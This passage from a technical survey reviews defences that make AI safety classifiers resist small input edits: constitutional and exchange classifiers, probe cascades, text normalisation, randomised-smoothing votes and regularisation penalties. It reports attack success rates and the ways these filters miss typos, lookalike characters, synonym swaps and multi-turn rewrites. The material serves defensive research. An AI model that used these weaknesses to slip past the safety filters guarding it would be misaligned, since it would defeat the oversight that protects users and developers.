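References improved every score, but they did not always make the classifier less sensitive to input changes. On I2P++, the average drop in score after an alteration grew from 0.083 to 0.133 with references, partly because the scores started higher.

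### Constitutional classifiers

Anthropic's constitutional classifiers are the best documented case of training on varied synthetic data. In *Constitutional Classifiers*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) started with a constitution, a written list of permitted and forbidden kinds of content. A language model used this list to generate prompts and answers of both kinds. The researchers then translated, paraphrased and reformatted them, added automatically generated attacks, and mixed in harmless material to keep false positives low.

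One classifier checks the user's input, and another checks the model's answer as it appears and can stop it at any token. On a sample of prompts from human testers, attacks succeeded 14% of the time against a model with safety training alone, 2% with an input classifier added, and 0.5% with both classifiers. But this prototype refused about 44% of Claude.ai traffic, which was too much for practical use.

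The next version protected Claude 3.5 Sonnet against requests about chemical weapons. It blocked over 95% of attempts to bypass the safeguards, compared with 14% without classifiers, on a test set that included methods absent from training. The classifiers increased refusals of ordinary traffic by 0.38 percentage points and computation by 23.7%. Sharma and colleagues also found that including more kinds of alteration in the training data generally raised the detection rate at a fixed false positive rate.

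Cunningham and colleagues found that separate input and output classifiers could each miss harm that was apparent only from the whole exchange. They replaced the two with an exchange classifier, which reads each answer together with its prompt, and later reduced the computation needed by using lighter first-stage classifiers. In the table, a serious vulnerability is a method that obtained detailed answers to more than five of eight forbidden questions.

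| System | Relative computing cost | Serious vulnerabilities found | Production traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input and output classifiers | 100% | 13 in 695,000 queries | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 150% | 2 in 226,000 | 0.038% |
| Small classifier, then a larger one | 27.8% | 5 in 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Linear probe, then a classifier | 3.5% | 1 in 198,000 | 0.050% |

Cost clearly fell, but the ranking of the systems by vulnerabilities is less clear. Finding one more vulnerability in the last system would have doubled its rate and put it above those of the second and third. The rewards for testers and some of the questions also changed between systems.

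The probe in the last system averages its scores over 16 consecutive tokens during training and uses a running average in operation, which keeps a single extreme score from deciding the result. A probe that used all the model's layers missed about 1.4% of the attacks in a collection of about 7,000 exchanges. Combining it with a fine-tuned classifier worked better than combining two fine-tuned classifiers, because the probe's scores were less correlated with the other classifier's.

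The final score is 0.55 times the probe's score plus 0.45 times the classifier's. If an edit lowers the probe's score by 4 and leaves the classifier's unchanged, the final score falls by only 2.2. This applies only if the probe's score stays high enough for the exchange to reach the classifier.

This first threshold can be low, because crossing it leads to a second check instead of a refusal. In David and colleagues' experiment, typos raised the share of malicious prompts missed to 14.6% at a false positive rate of 1%, but only to 3.3% at 5%. Their probe and data were different, but the result suggests that typos do less harm to a probe that only decides what to escalate.

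Kramár and colleagues apply two thresholds to a probe's score for Gemini. The probe decides cases that score very high or very low, and a prompted language model judges those in between. An edit that moves a harmful prompt from the top range to the middle therefore requires some extra computation but need not cause an error. *Exstill* (2026), a paper on chip design, reports that the probe sends about 8% of traffic to the language model, and that the combination outperforms the language model alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost.

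None of these results measures the effect of small edits alone. The human testers could rewrite a request completely or spread it over a long conversation, and the automated test set mixes many methods. A system that resists these attacks probably resists many typos too, but the published figures don't include a detection rate for requests with only two or three words changed.

### Normalising text

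Normalisation converts different ways of writing the same text into one standard form before classification. It can replace lookalike letters from other alphabets, remove invisible characters and fix odd spacing. This resembles Li and Vorobeychik's remedy of merging interchangeable words into one feature, but it works on characters.

*Baszta* (2026) measured how much normalisation helps a Polish safety classifier that assigns several labels, using 520 prompts and six kinds of alteration. The alterations lowered the macro F1 from 0.496 to 0.405, and normalisation recovered 0.069, about three quarters of the loss. It also reduced the share of individual labels that changed, from 8.7% to 3.0%. The method needs no retraining, and it leaves web addresses, email addresses and numbers alone to avoid corrupting them.

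Baszta's developers wrote both the alterations and the program that reverses them, and they acknowledge that this makes the test partly circular. An attacker could look for changes that the program does not reverse. This kind of normalisation also would not help when someone replaces a word with a synonym.

The timing of normalisation also matters. *DeBERTa-ConPara* (2026) describes a detector of AI-written text, which is not a safety classifier but faces similar alterations. Normalising new inputs was an effective defence, but normalising the training texts removed the altered examples that the detector could have learned from. The detector therefore trains on raw text and normalises only the inputs it classifies.

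### Voting over altered copies

Several methods adapt the voting used in randomised ablation to text. *CluCERT* (2025), for example, replaces random words with others of similar meaning and describes the vote as tolerant of sparse word changes.

*CERT-ED* (2024) deletes random tokens instead, which also covers insertions, because once a copy drops an added word, the rest is the same as before. Suppose each copy drops every token with a probability of 90%. A copy is then free of the attacker's influence if it drops all the tokens involved in the edits, so k edits can affect at most a share of

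1 − 0.9ᵏ

of the copies. Three edits can affect 27.1% of them, so a label with more than 77.1% of the votes is safe. Six edits can affect 46.9%, and seven more than half, at which point no vote is large enough.

Short prompts are again the main difficulty. At this deletion rate, about 28% of the copies of a 12-word prompt are empty, and the average copy contains just over one word. A lower rate preserves more of the text but also more of the attacker's edits. CERT-ED improves its results by fine-tuning the classifier on texts with deletions, but no training can recover a request from an empty copy.

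SmoothLLM protects the language model itself rather than a filter. *Algorithms for Adversarially Robust Deep Learning* (2025) explains that SmoothLLM generates an answer to each altered copy of a prompt, checks which answers are harmful, and returns one that agrees with the majority. Ten copies require ten answers, and the user receives a reply to a slightly garbled version of the question.

For models that process images and text, *Randomized Smoothing Meets Vision-Language Models* (2025) uses random noise in place of deletions. Its guarantee limits the length (ℓ2) of the change to

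σ × Φ⁻¹(p),

where σ is the strength of the noise, p is the winning label's share of the vote, and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse of the normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and a 99% share, the limit is 0.58. Turning a single pixel from black to white is a change of length 1.73, so this guarantee does not cover even one fully changed pixel.

### Penalties in safety classifiers

No published study appears to have varied the weight penalty of a safety classifier and measured its resistance to a few changed words or pixels. Where the word "regularisation" occurs in this literature, it often has another meaning. For example, the regularisation constant in Sharma and colleagues' output classifier multiplies an extra loss for predicting the next token, rather than penalising large weights.

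*Adversarially Robust Detection of Harmful Online Content* (2025) reviews two other kinds of penalty for text classifiers. One makes the embeddings of synonyms more similar, which helps against replaced words but not against misspellings or rewritten sentences. The other penalises differences between the outputs for clean and attacked texts, much as TRADES does, and may not help against attacks missing from training. Either penalty achieves little if it is too weak and can reduce accuracy on clean text if it is too strong.

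*S-GBT* (2026) is the closest work to the missing study. It adds a penalty designed to certify general text classifiers against word substitutions. The penalty depends on second derivatives, which measure how much the effect of one change varies with the others. A linear score has zero second derivatives whatever its weights, so the penalty would do nothing for a linear word-count filter, where an ℓ∞ penalty works best. The method also assumes that the text keeps its length, so it does not cover inserted or deleted words.

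Without a direct study, results from spam and Android malware detection are the best guide for harmful-prompt filters that count words. For fine-tuned guard models, the closest evidence comes from image networks, where penalising changes in the output helped only when training included a strong attack.

Any effect of the penalty could also be hard to distinguish from that of the training data. When Krasnodębska and colleagues gave HerBERT more training examples, its loss from random edits rose from 0.014 to 0.056.
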